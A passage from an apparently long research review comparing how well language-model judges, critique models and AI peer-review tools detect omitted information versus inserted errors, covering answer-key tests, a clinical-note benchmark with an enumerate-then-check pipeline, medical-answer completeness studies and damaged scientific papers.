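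For the rule-based keys, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.40 for wrong entries and from −0.01 to 0.20 for deleted ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 detects wrong entries well above its false-alarm rate, but that they can't distinguish its detection rate for deleted entries from its false-alarm rate. An earlier run of the same test gave +0.28 for wrong entries and +0.04 for deleted ones.

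However, the subtraction penalizes reviewers heavily on omissions, because a correct key counts as a false alarm if the reviewer adds any word, but a deleted entry counts as found only if the reviewer names that exact word. A reviewer that added one random word to every key would have a false-alarm rate of 100% and recover very few deleted entries, so the difference would be close to −1. GPT-5.1 named 64% of the deleted words on the rule-based keys, much better than guessing. The same problem affects removals less, because a key has only a few entries and a random removal is more likely to hit a planted one.

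The difference matters to a supervisor because it measures how much she can infer from an addition about whether the key was incomplete. Here she could infer very little, since GPT-5.1 added words to more than half of the complete keys. But under a mechanical rule she can check each proposed word in a second and discard the bad ones. With synonyms she would have to argue about many of them, and in a review of a large codebase each false complaint might take her ten minutes.

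On the synonym keys, the gap in raw rates between wrong and deleted entries was 61 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B as the reviewer and 29 with GPT-5.1. The false alarms suggest that part of this improvement comes from a greater tendency to add words, so the raw rates alone may overstate how quickly stronger models are closing the gap.

### Judging items and listing them

Chen and colleagues compared judging words one at a time with listing all the words that fit a rule, which separately tests whether a model can produce the items itself. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored lower on listing, as did every other model they tested this way.

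Among the Qwen2.5 models, the F1 for judging rose from 0.60 at the smallest size (3B) to 0.77 at the largest (72B), and the F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48, which still left a gap of 0.29 at the largest size. The gap was nearly as wide for rules about numbers, such as "is even". The models judged almost perfectly whether numbers fit these rules, but they still made mistakes when listing the numbers that did.

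Some of the difference comes from the format. Words that weren't among the fifteen made up 42% of the smallest model's output. With a form that had a box to tick for every word, the 14B model's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached when judging the words one at a time. The form resembles a checklist, since the model has to decide about each item.

A low listing score can reflect extra items as well as omissions. To check whether training for short, decisive answers had taught the models to stop early, Chen and colleagues tested a 7B model without that training. It listed 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, and its F1 was the same as the trained version's. Much of the error consisted of extra items, as with the code changes in *AbsenceBench*.

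Asking several times didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the researchers sampled ten lists from a model, pooled them, and had the same model judge every entry. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the correct entries, and the filtered result was no better overall than a single attempt. A critic that brainstorms its own checklist could have the same trouble. It can't check for a requirement it never wrote down, and it may keep requirements it should have thrown out.

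Reasoning made the biggest difference, because it lets a model use what it lists to make a judgment. It closed GPT-5.1's gap on the word rules and cut Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.08 to 0.04.

On the programming tests, which have no compact rule, Opus's gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1's didn't shrink. Chen and colleagues ran the reasoning condition only on writing lists and tests, not on reviewing answer keys. Reasoning would very likely also help a reviewer look through fifteen words for a missing one. Nobody has tested whether it helps with synonyms, where no rule exists.

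### How closely either test resembles a review

In *AbsenceBench*, the prompt contains every deleted line, so the model only has to compare two texts. In the synonym test, the reviewer has to think of the missing word before it can judge whether the word belongs. A model could be nearly perfect at the first task and poor at the second, so Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on poems are no evidence that it would recover deleted synonyms. The rule-based keys fall in between, because the reviewer sees all the candidates but has to apply the rule to them itself.

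The missing backup in the migration plan is closest to the rule-based keys if the reviewer has the company's rule. The missing rollback plan is more like a deleted synonym if no rule mentions it. The reviewer has to think of a rollback plan unprompted and then decide whether the migration needs one.

Both tests also include a direct prompt for omissions. The *AbsenceBench* prompts are requests to identify missing lines, and the reviewer of an answer key has a space for additions, which may be one reason GPT-5.1 added words to so many complete keys. A critique model normally gets a general request to find problems. It might report only wrong lines and overlook omissions, or it might raise fewer false alarms because nothing in the prompt suggests that something is missing.

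*AbsenceBench* calls its task a minimum that any model should pass and expects other kinds of material to be harder. That seems likely for a missing control experiment that only a specialist would think of, but it is less clear for a backup missing from a migration plan. A model can't learn from other texts which line of an obscure poem should come next, but one trained on thousands of migration plans may well expect a backup before the data is copied. The remaining steps can also reveal the omission if one of them refers to the backup. Synonyms in an answer key and lines in a random sequence of numbers don't depend on each other in this way, so a model could do badly on both tests and still notice that the plan has no backup.

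## The clinical-note experiment: added errors against removed facts

A clinical note is more like ordinary work than a poem or a list of synonyms, because its facts depend on each other. Its reviewer also has a transcript of the consultation to compare it with, but no complete version of the note. Fox and colleagues planted flaws in such notes and gave them to the same judges. Each flawed note has one flaw, either an added error or a removed fact, and a matching version without it. Each judge is a language model that reads the transcript and one note, then returns a verdict or a score.

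### Why clinicians' notes failed as an answer key

Two public collections pair transcripts with notes that clinicians wrote. PriMock57 contains British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American visits. To check whether the notes were complete, the team first had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In one case the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

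A tester who used the notes as an answer key would count many correct complaints about missing facts as false alarms. These figures don't show that the clinicians documented badly, because the model applied a strict standard and PriMock57's notes are terse by design.

Fox and colleagues built their key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts that a complete note should contain. It supported each fact with a short quotation.
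2. Three more model calls looked for unsupported facts, for trivia and important gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. The team dropped lists that still had serious problems after one revision.
3. A model separated core facts, without which a clinician would call the note deficient, from contextual ones.
4. A model repaired the clinician's note until it agreed with the transcript and contained the core facts. This took between 15 and 19 edits per note on average.

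The team tested the first step on 27 consultations they had written themselves, along with lists of the required facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists. It also listed more facts per consultation, 42 compared with 24, which made the third step necessary. The repairs were less reliable, and 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

### Removing a fact completely

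Deleting a fact was difficult because facts were often repeated within a note. A model mapped every mention of 1,791 facts in the clean notes, and 574 of the facts (32%) appeared in more than one place. To remove a fact completely, the team deleted every mention and tidied the grammar. Models from two developers then checked the result.

Of 126 attempts to delete a fact from a note, 55 (44%) failed. In 29, some trace of the fact survived, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Other attempts deleted a second fact by accident or removed text that did not state the target fact, and some failed in several ways. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a checker rejected one deletion because the line "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today" still partly conveyed the missing fact.

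Some of the failures came from vague targets, such as a patient's whole "surgical and medical history", so the 44% doesn't measure how often removing a single well-defined fact fails. But the same problem can occur outside medicine, since a later step of a migration plan may still mention the deleted backup.

The team made these traces part of the design. Suppose a note records a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder, under "Examination" and again in the doctor's reasoning. The evaluation set has three levels of omission:

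- In a complete removal (150 pairs), no mention survives.
- In a fragment trace (86 pairs), part of the fact survives, such as a remark that the abdomen was tender.
- In a restatement trace (57 pairs), the main entry is gone but a full second mention survives, here in the doctor's reasoning.

Two models also used a written rubric to grade how much each omission matters. An omission is critical if it might change what the next clinician does or if it removes a safety net, supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. When the models disagreed, the team used the lower grade. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without written guidance, kappa had been only 0.18, although that figure comes from a different pair of models and a smaller set of items.

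Besides the 293 omission pairs, there are 202 commission pairs, of which 95 add a false statement and 107 alter a true one. There are only 112 clean twins because several flawed notes can share one.

### Why the experiment needs two measures

The first measure is paired discrimination, which counts a tie as half a win. One judge scored the omission note below its twin in 27% of pairs and tied in 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585. Sampling the judge eight times and combining the scores raised the share of wins to 43%, but much of this gain came from breaking ties, and paired discrimination rose only to 0.634.

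A judge can have a perfect paired discrimination of 1.0 and still be useless in practice. Its users don't have a clean version of each note for comparison, so they need a single cut-off score to identify flawed notes. Suppose the judge always scores a flawed note one point below its clean version, but clean notes range from 5 to 10 because some consultations are harder to summarise. No single cut-off then separates flawed notes from clean ones.

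The second measure is therefore the share of omission notes that the judge flags when shown each note alone, reported next to its false-alarm rate on clean notes. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. But a poor result could mean only that the tester chose a bad cut-off. Paired discrimination needs no cut-off, so it helps to show whether the judge can detect the omission.

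### Eight judges, two kinds of flaw

The main judge was GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The team varied what the judge checked (only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete), how it answered (yes or no, or a score out of 10), and how many times they asked it (once or eight).

| Checks for | Answer | Calls | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omission notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
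|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
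| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs were much better at detecting added errors than omissions. None detected omissions in single notes reliably enough to be useful. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

The first four rows are a weak test because nobody told those judges to look for omissions. A judge that checks only whether statements are supported should score about 0.5 when the only flaw is a missing fact. The last four rows are the fair comparison, with scores of 0.79 to 0.94 for commissions and 0.54 to 0.63 for omissions.

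The two sets of pairs also differ in ways that could exaggerate the gap. More than nine in ten of the commissions are critical, compared with about half of the omissions. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because the best design still scored 0.683 on critical omissions. Traces of the removed facts left in the notes don't explain it either, since the same design scored 0.690 on complete removals.

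The commission pairs pose a harder problem because they all come from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which a model rewrote the notes. When the team counted only the newer omission pairs, the best design's gap between commissions and omissions widened from 0.305 to 0.329, so mixing old and new omissions did not create the gap. However, the older commissions could still be unusually easy to spot.

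The team partly addressed this with MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. All five of MEDEC's error types replace correct content with incorrect content, so it contains no omissions, and a judge could do well on it while missing every absent fact. The best of the eight designs scored 0.827 on MEDEC, which is below its 0.939 on the planted commissions but still far above 0.634. The planted commissions may have been easier to detect, although MEDEC also provides no transcript to check against.

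The gap also appeared with a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested with two of the eight designs. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. With the better design, it flagged about 20% of the omission notes and 2% of the clean ones, which meets the team's definition of usable detection. The finding that judges can't detect omissions on single notes is therefore specific to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but the gap between the two kinds of flaw is more general.

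### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Each of the three choices in the table helped a little. On average, adding completeness to the instructions and asking for a score each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05, and asking eight times raised it by 0.04. But the judges that flagged more notes with omissions also flagged more clean notes.

The company behind the study uses a judge whose prompt contains the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions worked better, nearly doubling detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. That rate is slightly above the 10% limit, but a clinic that could tolerate it might find the improvement worthwhile.

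The team also tried GEPA, a program that automatically searches for better prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read descriptions of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps promising rewrites. In the most careful search, one rewrite scored 5.2 points higher than the original prompt on paired discrimination across the 20 consultations used to select it, but the gain was not statistically significant. On 47 consultations that the team had set aside, it scored 2.3 points lower than the original.

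The searches ran every candidate prompt without reasoning, so a prompt that told the judge to work through a long procedure had little chance to be effective. An early search had produced such a prompt, so we should read the search results with this handicap in mind.

### Enumerate-then-check, step by step

The remedy that worked best changes the task. "Is anything missing?" becomes a series of questions about particular facts. The full pipeline in Fox and colleagues runs as follows:

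1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript. It never sees the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list. The average list had 39 facts.
2. A second model removes unsupported, duplicate and unnecessary facts, leaving about 38, and grades each as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
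4. A model takes a second look at the facts marked absent. It can overrule the judge only by quoting the passage that contains the fact.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

If the last step had instead averaged the verdicts into a score for how much of the list the note covers, it would have found fewer omission notes. One missing fact out of 38 changes that score by less than three percentage points, which is easily lost among ordinary differences between notes. Using the same verdicts on the set-aside consultations, the rule found 20.6% of the omission notes and the averaged score found 7.6%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

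On the full evaluation set, the pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 omission notes (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean ones (2.7%). It found 39.7% of the critical omissions. The team devised the rule after seeing some of the results, but it did slightly better (27.8%) on the omission pairs they hadn't used for this. When they extended the rule to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because even a good note leaves out many supporting facts.

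The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it. Among the ordinary judges, the closest to a critique model was a single prompt with eight worked examples that asked for a list of omissions. It listed critical omissions for 9.6% of the notes with facts removed and 0.9% of the clean ones. Its recall was poor, but it cost half a cent per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

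To find out which part of the procedure helps, the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked it for one overall score. The judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline with a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect when their models listed words more accurately on a form with a box for each word.

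Enumerate-then-check is weak at detecting commissions because adding a false statement doesn't remove any required fact. The pipeline's averaged score reached only 0.661 on commission pairs, so anyone who uses it needs a second judge to look for false statements.

The test may also be circular, because the same model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the fact lists for both the benchmark and the pipeline. The clean notes had been repaired to contain the facts this model listed as important, so the pipeline should find few gaps in them. As a check, the team built a cruder version with different prompts, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the lists. It reached 0.801 on the same set-aside pairs, so the high paired scores don't depend on sharing a model with the benchmark. The low false-alarm rate might depend on it, since the cruder version flagged 98.7% of clean notes under its own rule. Even with the best cut-off,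 the cruder version found only 20.9% of omission notes at a 10% false-alarm rate.

The authors work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. A physician who did not know which judge had produced which verdict sided with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes the team selected, but the physician was also an author. The team has released the pairs, prompts and benchmark judgements, so other researchers can rerun the comparison.

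### The single-call version and the effect of reasoning

The prompt from the early GEPA search tells the judge to mentally list the important facts before checking the note for each one. Without reasoning, the judge performed poorly, flagging 23.0% of omission notes and 21.9% of clean ones. With the same prompt, high reasoning effort and a 12,000-token limit, it gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower.

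In a majority vote over three runs, this single-call version flagged 36.9% of the omission notes and 6.2% of the clean ones. It found 58.9% of the critical omissions, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost per call, and scored 0.978 on commission pairs. However, its detection rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Most of the notes it catches score exactly 9, and flagging only notes below 9 reduces detection to 14.3%. It also gives only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

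Neither method comes close to finding every omission. For comparison, Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, though on a different task.

Reasoning also raised an ordinary completeness judge from 0.570 to 0.670 on the set-aside pairs, but it barely changed the judge with eight worked examples. An ordinary judge with both reasoning and the pipeline's fact list reached 0.699, still below the simpler pipeline's 0.786, so more thinking time doesn't explain the pipeline's whole advantage. Paired discrimination on commissions rose as well, so reasoning did not close the gap between the two kinds of flaw, though this result rests on only 20 commission pairs.

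It is less clear that listing the facts explains the single-call version's success. With reasoning on, it scored 0.669 on omissions, and the ordinary completeness judge scored 0.670. Nobody tested whether the ordinary judge would also give clean notes a perfect 10, which would allow the same simple cut-off.

The Gemini results suggest that it might. When the team counted any score below 10 as a flag, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ordinary completeness prompt and minimal reasoning flagged 44.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The team discounts this result because the cut-off may not work on other notes, but the single-call version has the same limitation. The evidence for the full pipeline is stronger. When Gemini did the checking, both versions of the pipeline scored about 0.8 on omissions, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary Gemini judge on the same pairs.

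### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods almost always missed omissions with a restatement trace. The pipeline flagged none of the 57, and the single-call version flagged four. The single-call version found 53.3% of the complete removals and 27.9% of the fragment traces, so its detection rate fell as more of the fact survived.

The judges were arguably right, since the note still contains the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who checks only one section could miss it. But in 37 of the 61, the mention was in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note would see it.

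The prompts reflect one side of this disagreement. In the simpler pipeline, the judge is instructed to count a fact as captured even when it is "recorded in an unexpected section of the note". In the single-call prompt, the judge is instructed not to penalise "recording a fact once". A judge that ignores a restatement trace is following these instructions, so its score of nearly zero is partly a result of how the task is defined.

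If a fact has to appear under a particular heading, the tester must say so in the requirement. The team suggests checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into finding misplaced facts, but they haven't tested this.

### The same judges on real notes

Every flawed note in the benchmark has one planted flaw, but real notes often have several. The team therefore ran three judges, with the same rules as before, on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. The census panel had verified an omission in 87 of these and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

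| Judge | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-call version | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose, but false alarms also rose, reaching about eight times the benchmark rate for the pipeline and seven times for the single-call version. Real notes are less complete than the repaired ones. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the "false" alarms may also be correct, since the census panel was strict and may have missed omissions.

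The detection figures are hard to interpret too. The 87 notes had 284 verified errors of all kinds, an average of more than three each, so the two judges that return only a score may have flagged many of the notes for a wrong dose or an invented finding rather than an omission. The pipeline names the facts it considers missing, so the team could compare them with the panel's findings. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged, it named a fact that matched the verified omission, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

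The cut-offs need resetting for each new source of notes. When the team flagged only notes that scored below 8, the single-call version found 32.2% of the omission notes at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They chose that cut-off using the same notes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They did not reset the pipeline's rule, so they have not shown that the pipeline can achieve a false-alarm rate below 10% on real notes.

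### Other tests of completeness

Judging medical advice is harder, because no transcript contains the missing facts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could tell complete chatbot answers from incomplete ones. They used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench and 540 answers from MedExpert, two datasets annotated by clinicians. The models' AUC, the probability that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Even with the models' ratings, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

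Adding examples to the prompt made the judges call more answers incomplete. With a three-point rating scale, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's recall on HealthBench rose from 4% to 47%. The AUC was flat overall, as DeLucia and colleagues report, but with these prompts it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

Checklists did not help when the models had to write them. On MedExpert, judges that generated their own checklist for each question had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. The pipeline for clinical notes could take its facts from the transcript, but these judges had to infer from medical knowledge what the answer should have included. On HealthBench, the judges received checklists from clinicians and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. Those scores are inflated because another model used the same checklists to decide which answers counted as complete.

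The judge and the clinicians also often disagreed about what was missing from answers they both considered incomplete. The judge identified the same core omission in only 24.6% of these cases, and in 30.2% its reasons were entirely different. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. A critique model that named the wrong omission would be of little use here, even if its verdict was correct.

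This study had no commission flaws for comparison, so it can't show that omissions are harder to find. Two studies cited in the appendix of Fox and colleagues compare the two kinds of flaw. Dahlberg and colleagues found that a clinical judge's scores changed about half as much after deletions as after modifications, in three languages. Hussain and colleagues found the reverse with mental-health chatbots, where detection had a higher F1 for omissions than for hallucinations.

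Fox and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different task and to F1, which depends on how common each flaw is, as it did with the deleted lines in *AbsenceBench*. We don't know how much of the difference this explains, so we shouldn't assume that omissions are harder to detect in every setting.

The more recent *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gets its list of required facts differently. It trains a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would include in their summary. For a new AI-written summary, it takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences as the list and has a language model check whether the summary covers them.

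Two clinicians reviewed the system's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline in which a language model judged importance. These omissions were natural, which is an advantage over planted ones, but the test measures only how many reported omissions were real, not how many the system missed. Because the system learns from clinicians' summaries, it will tend to rank low anything that clinicians habitually leave out, even when leaving it out is a mistake.

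## Deleted information in scientific papers

Unlike a judge of clinical notes, a referee for a scientific journal has no transcript to check against, so the referee can notice an omission only by knowing what papers of that kind should report. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on this by altering some passages of psychology papers and deleting others.

### A hundred errors in ten papers

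Litvak listed 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to conclusions that generalise too far, and planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set. To make the errors harder to find, Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. One deletion removed a statistical transformation required for a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies). Another removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

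Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran the damaged papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model then checked whether any issue they raised matched a planted error.

| System | Planted errors caught | Issues raised in the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
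| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, but different models caught different ones. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93.

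The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one, Litvak deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration (publishing a study plan before collecting the data), along with the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. The results stay the same, but readers can no longer rule out p-hacking (trying several outcomes or analyses and reporting only the ones that worked). If researchers test five unrelated outcomes on which a treatment has no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they then report only that outcome, readers can't tell that they tested the others.

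### How much harder were the omissions?

Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 planted errors were omissions, so we can't use the paper to calculate recall on omissions. The planted errors and the systems' reviews are public, so someone could label each error and calculate that recall.

Together, the systems missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions, so they caught every error of commission. If m of the 100 errors were omissions, the systems' pooled recall on omissions was (m − 7)/m.

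| Omissions among the 100 errors (assumed) | Pooled recall on omissions | Chance that seven random errors are all omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 80 | 91% | 20% |

All seven missed errors are very unlikely to be omissions by chance unless most of the planted errors were omissions. However, the last column treats the errors as independent, and a system that misses one deleted disclosure may well miss them all.

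We can't even tell which kind of flaw was harder for a single system. If half of the errors were omissions, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning might have caught all 50 commissions and 21 omissions (42%), or 28 commissions (56%) and 43 omissions (86%).

Litvak revised the test set to make it difficult and may have chosen especially obscure deletions, which also complicates the comparison. So if inserted mistakes were too easy and deletions were not, that is only informal evidence that omissions are harder for these systems. A fair comparison would need omissions and inserted mistakes of similar importance, chosen without regard to whether models had missed them.

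### Systems that raise more issues

Ranking the eleven systems by the number of issues they raised gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the two GPT-5.5 versions swap places. A reviewer that raises fifty issues per paper has more chances to mention a planted error than one that raises twelve, and Litvak didn't measure false positives. The original papers have their own flaws, so we can't treat all the other issues GPT-5.5 raised as false alarms.

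Raising more issues also gives the matching model more chances to make mistakes. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning raised 512 issues, and comparing each with the ten errors in its paper makes 5,120 pairs. If the matching model wrongly accepted one pair in 500, a hypothetical rate, it could credit GPT-5.5 with about ten errors it hadn't found, but Reviewer3 with only two or three. Litvak spot-checked matches but didn't verify all the errors by hand, and warns against reading much into small differences between systems.

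The ranking also depends on the type of error. Refine.ink was among the best at finding problems with study design and statistics, but among the worst at noticing incomplete reporting. A journal that wants to find missing disclosures could therefore choose the wrong tool if it looks only at the total.

### Tests built on replaced text

Litvak cites very similar results from Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They made 3,365 edits to 74 papers in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. On a subset of 24 papers, the best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The match with Litvak's 71 is probably a coincidence, since the errors and scoring differ.

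Some of Nguyen and colleagues' edits create omissions. A proof may cover only positive numbers but claim a result for all numbers, or a theorem may lose a condition it needs. They don't score these edits separately. They count missing cases as reasoning errors, together with circular arguments and invalid inferences, and the best system caught 70% of all reasoning errors.

Their method also excludes the kind of omission that Litvak's systems missed. One model rewrites a passage, and a second keeps the edit only if the new text or another part of the paper shows that the edit is wrong. A reviewer gets credit only for quoting the altered text, at least roughly, and explaining the error. Deleting a statement about exclusions would usually fail at both stages, because the remaining text would not reveal an error and the reviewer would have no altered text to quote.

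A benchmark of contradictions can't include pure deletions at all. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 machine-learning papers. For each paper, a model drew a graph of the claims and the evidence for them, then replaced statements at different distances from the main claim. Every planted flaw is therefore a commission. If a set of statements is consistent, any smaller set taken from it is consistent too, so removing whole statements can never create a contradiction. (Removing the word "not" can, but that changes a statement.)

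The graph could still help test whether models notice omissions, because it records which evidence supports each claim. A tester could delete the evidence, keep the claim, and know exactly what was missing. Teo and colleagues used the graph only to decide which statements to replace and to estimate how serious each contradiction was.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker that caught 60% of 90 planted errors. They told it not to comment on experimental design, which ruled out reports of missing experiments. They also used it to estimate that published AI papers contain an average of 4.7 mistakes. That figure covers formulas, tables, cross-references and incorrect text, so it is weak evidence of how often papers leave out necessary information.

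### Deleted baselines and metrics

The clearest exception is LimitGen, a benchmark by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*. They used GPT-4o to damage papers on language processing, and people checked the results. The 1,000 examples fall into eleven types. Seven of these, with 645 examples, consist of deletions:

| Deleted material | Examples |
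|---|---|
| Data preparation | 125 |
| Analysis of results | 125 |
| Evaluation metric | 125 |
| Related literature | 83 |
| Dataset | 63 |
| Baseline (an established method used for comparison) | 62 |
| Ablation study (a test of what one component contributes) | 62 |

Xu and colleagues score each type of flaw separately, and in their results omissions aren't always harder to notice. Models did best on flaws in the analysis of results, all of which were deletions, and worst on flaws in the literature review, where two-thirds of the examples were added or altered text. They also noticed missing data preparation more often than an unsuitable method that had replaced the original one.

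The scoring makes some omissions easy to guess. The prompt names the part of the paper to criticise, such as its analysis of results. The model may list three limitations and gets credit if any is of the right type. The only two types for analysis of results are a missing analysis and a missing metric. A model that told every author to add an error analysis and another metric would get credit for all 250 of these flaws without reading the papers. Xu and colleagues don't report how often models make the same complaints about the undamaged papers.

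A second score measures how closely the model's complaint matches the planted flaw, and it suggests that many of the correct answers were vague. GPT-4o named the right type in 52% of the examples and averaged 1.34 out of 5, with wrong types scored as zero. It therefore averaged about 2.6 on the examples it got right, between "loosely related" and "related but not identical". Human experts named the right type in 86% of the examples they tried, and averaged about 4.1 on those. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed.

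Two published examples show that some deletions are harder to notice than others. In one, the damaged paper no longer compares its emotion-recognition system with any baseline, but it still claims that the system "significantly improves" the scores. A referee can ask what that improvement is relative to. In the other, the original paper reported that a rival model was consistently more accurate, although the new model was better on another metric. The damaged version leaves out accuracy. The remaining text reads like an ordinary favourable result, so a referee would have to think of asking about accuracy unprompted.

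Giving GPT-4o related papers raised its score from 52% to 64%. Across models, related papers helped most with experimental design, which covers baselines, datasets and ablations. They probably act as an informal checklist here, since they show which comparisons are usual in the field.

### What a reporting standard settles

A reporting standard lists what authors must state in every paper of a certain kind. It plays the same role as the company's backup rule in the migration plan. Suppose a journal requires authors to state whether they preregistered the study and how many participants they excluded, even if the number is zero. A paper that doesn't mention exclusions then has an omission flaw, whether or not the researchers excluded anyone. Two raters can check this from the paper alone.

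If a journal requires authors to report only the exclusions they made, a paper without exclusions may properly say nothing about them. A referee then can't tell whether a paper that mentions no exclusions had none or left them out, unless the numbers show it. For example, if 240 people took part and the analysis covers 228, the paper has to account for the other 12.

A rule that authors must explain how they computed each measure is slightly less clear-cut, because they can always give more detail. For an anxiety questionnaire, a tester could require enough information for another researcher to compute the same scores from the same answers. Authors would then have to state which questions they counted and whether they added or averaged the answers, but not which font the questionnaire used. Without such a limit, complaints about missing detail soon annoy authors. Nguyen and colleagues put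 one of the review systems online and had a model classify the 283 comments that users voted down. The model classified 43 of them (15%) as unreasonable requests for detail.

Litvak didn't score the deletions against a reporting standard. The list of 62 error types draws partly on INSPECT-SR, a checklist for spotting problematic clinical trials, but including an error type on the list doesn't establish that a particular paper needed the deleted sentence. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would "certainly ask" about unreported measures. That seems right if the journal requires a statement about them, but otherwise a referee might reasonably say nothing, and the seven missed errors would look less like failures.

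A standard would also allow a more informative experiment, in which the systems are given the journal's list of required disclosures. If they then found the missing disclosures, their problem would be not knowing or not remembering what to look for, but if they still missed them, they would be failing at checking the paper. Litvak doesn't report giving the systems such a list.

### When a missing experiment is a matter of judgement

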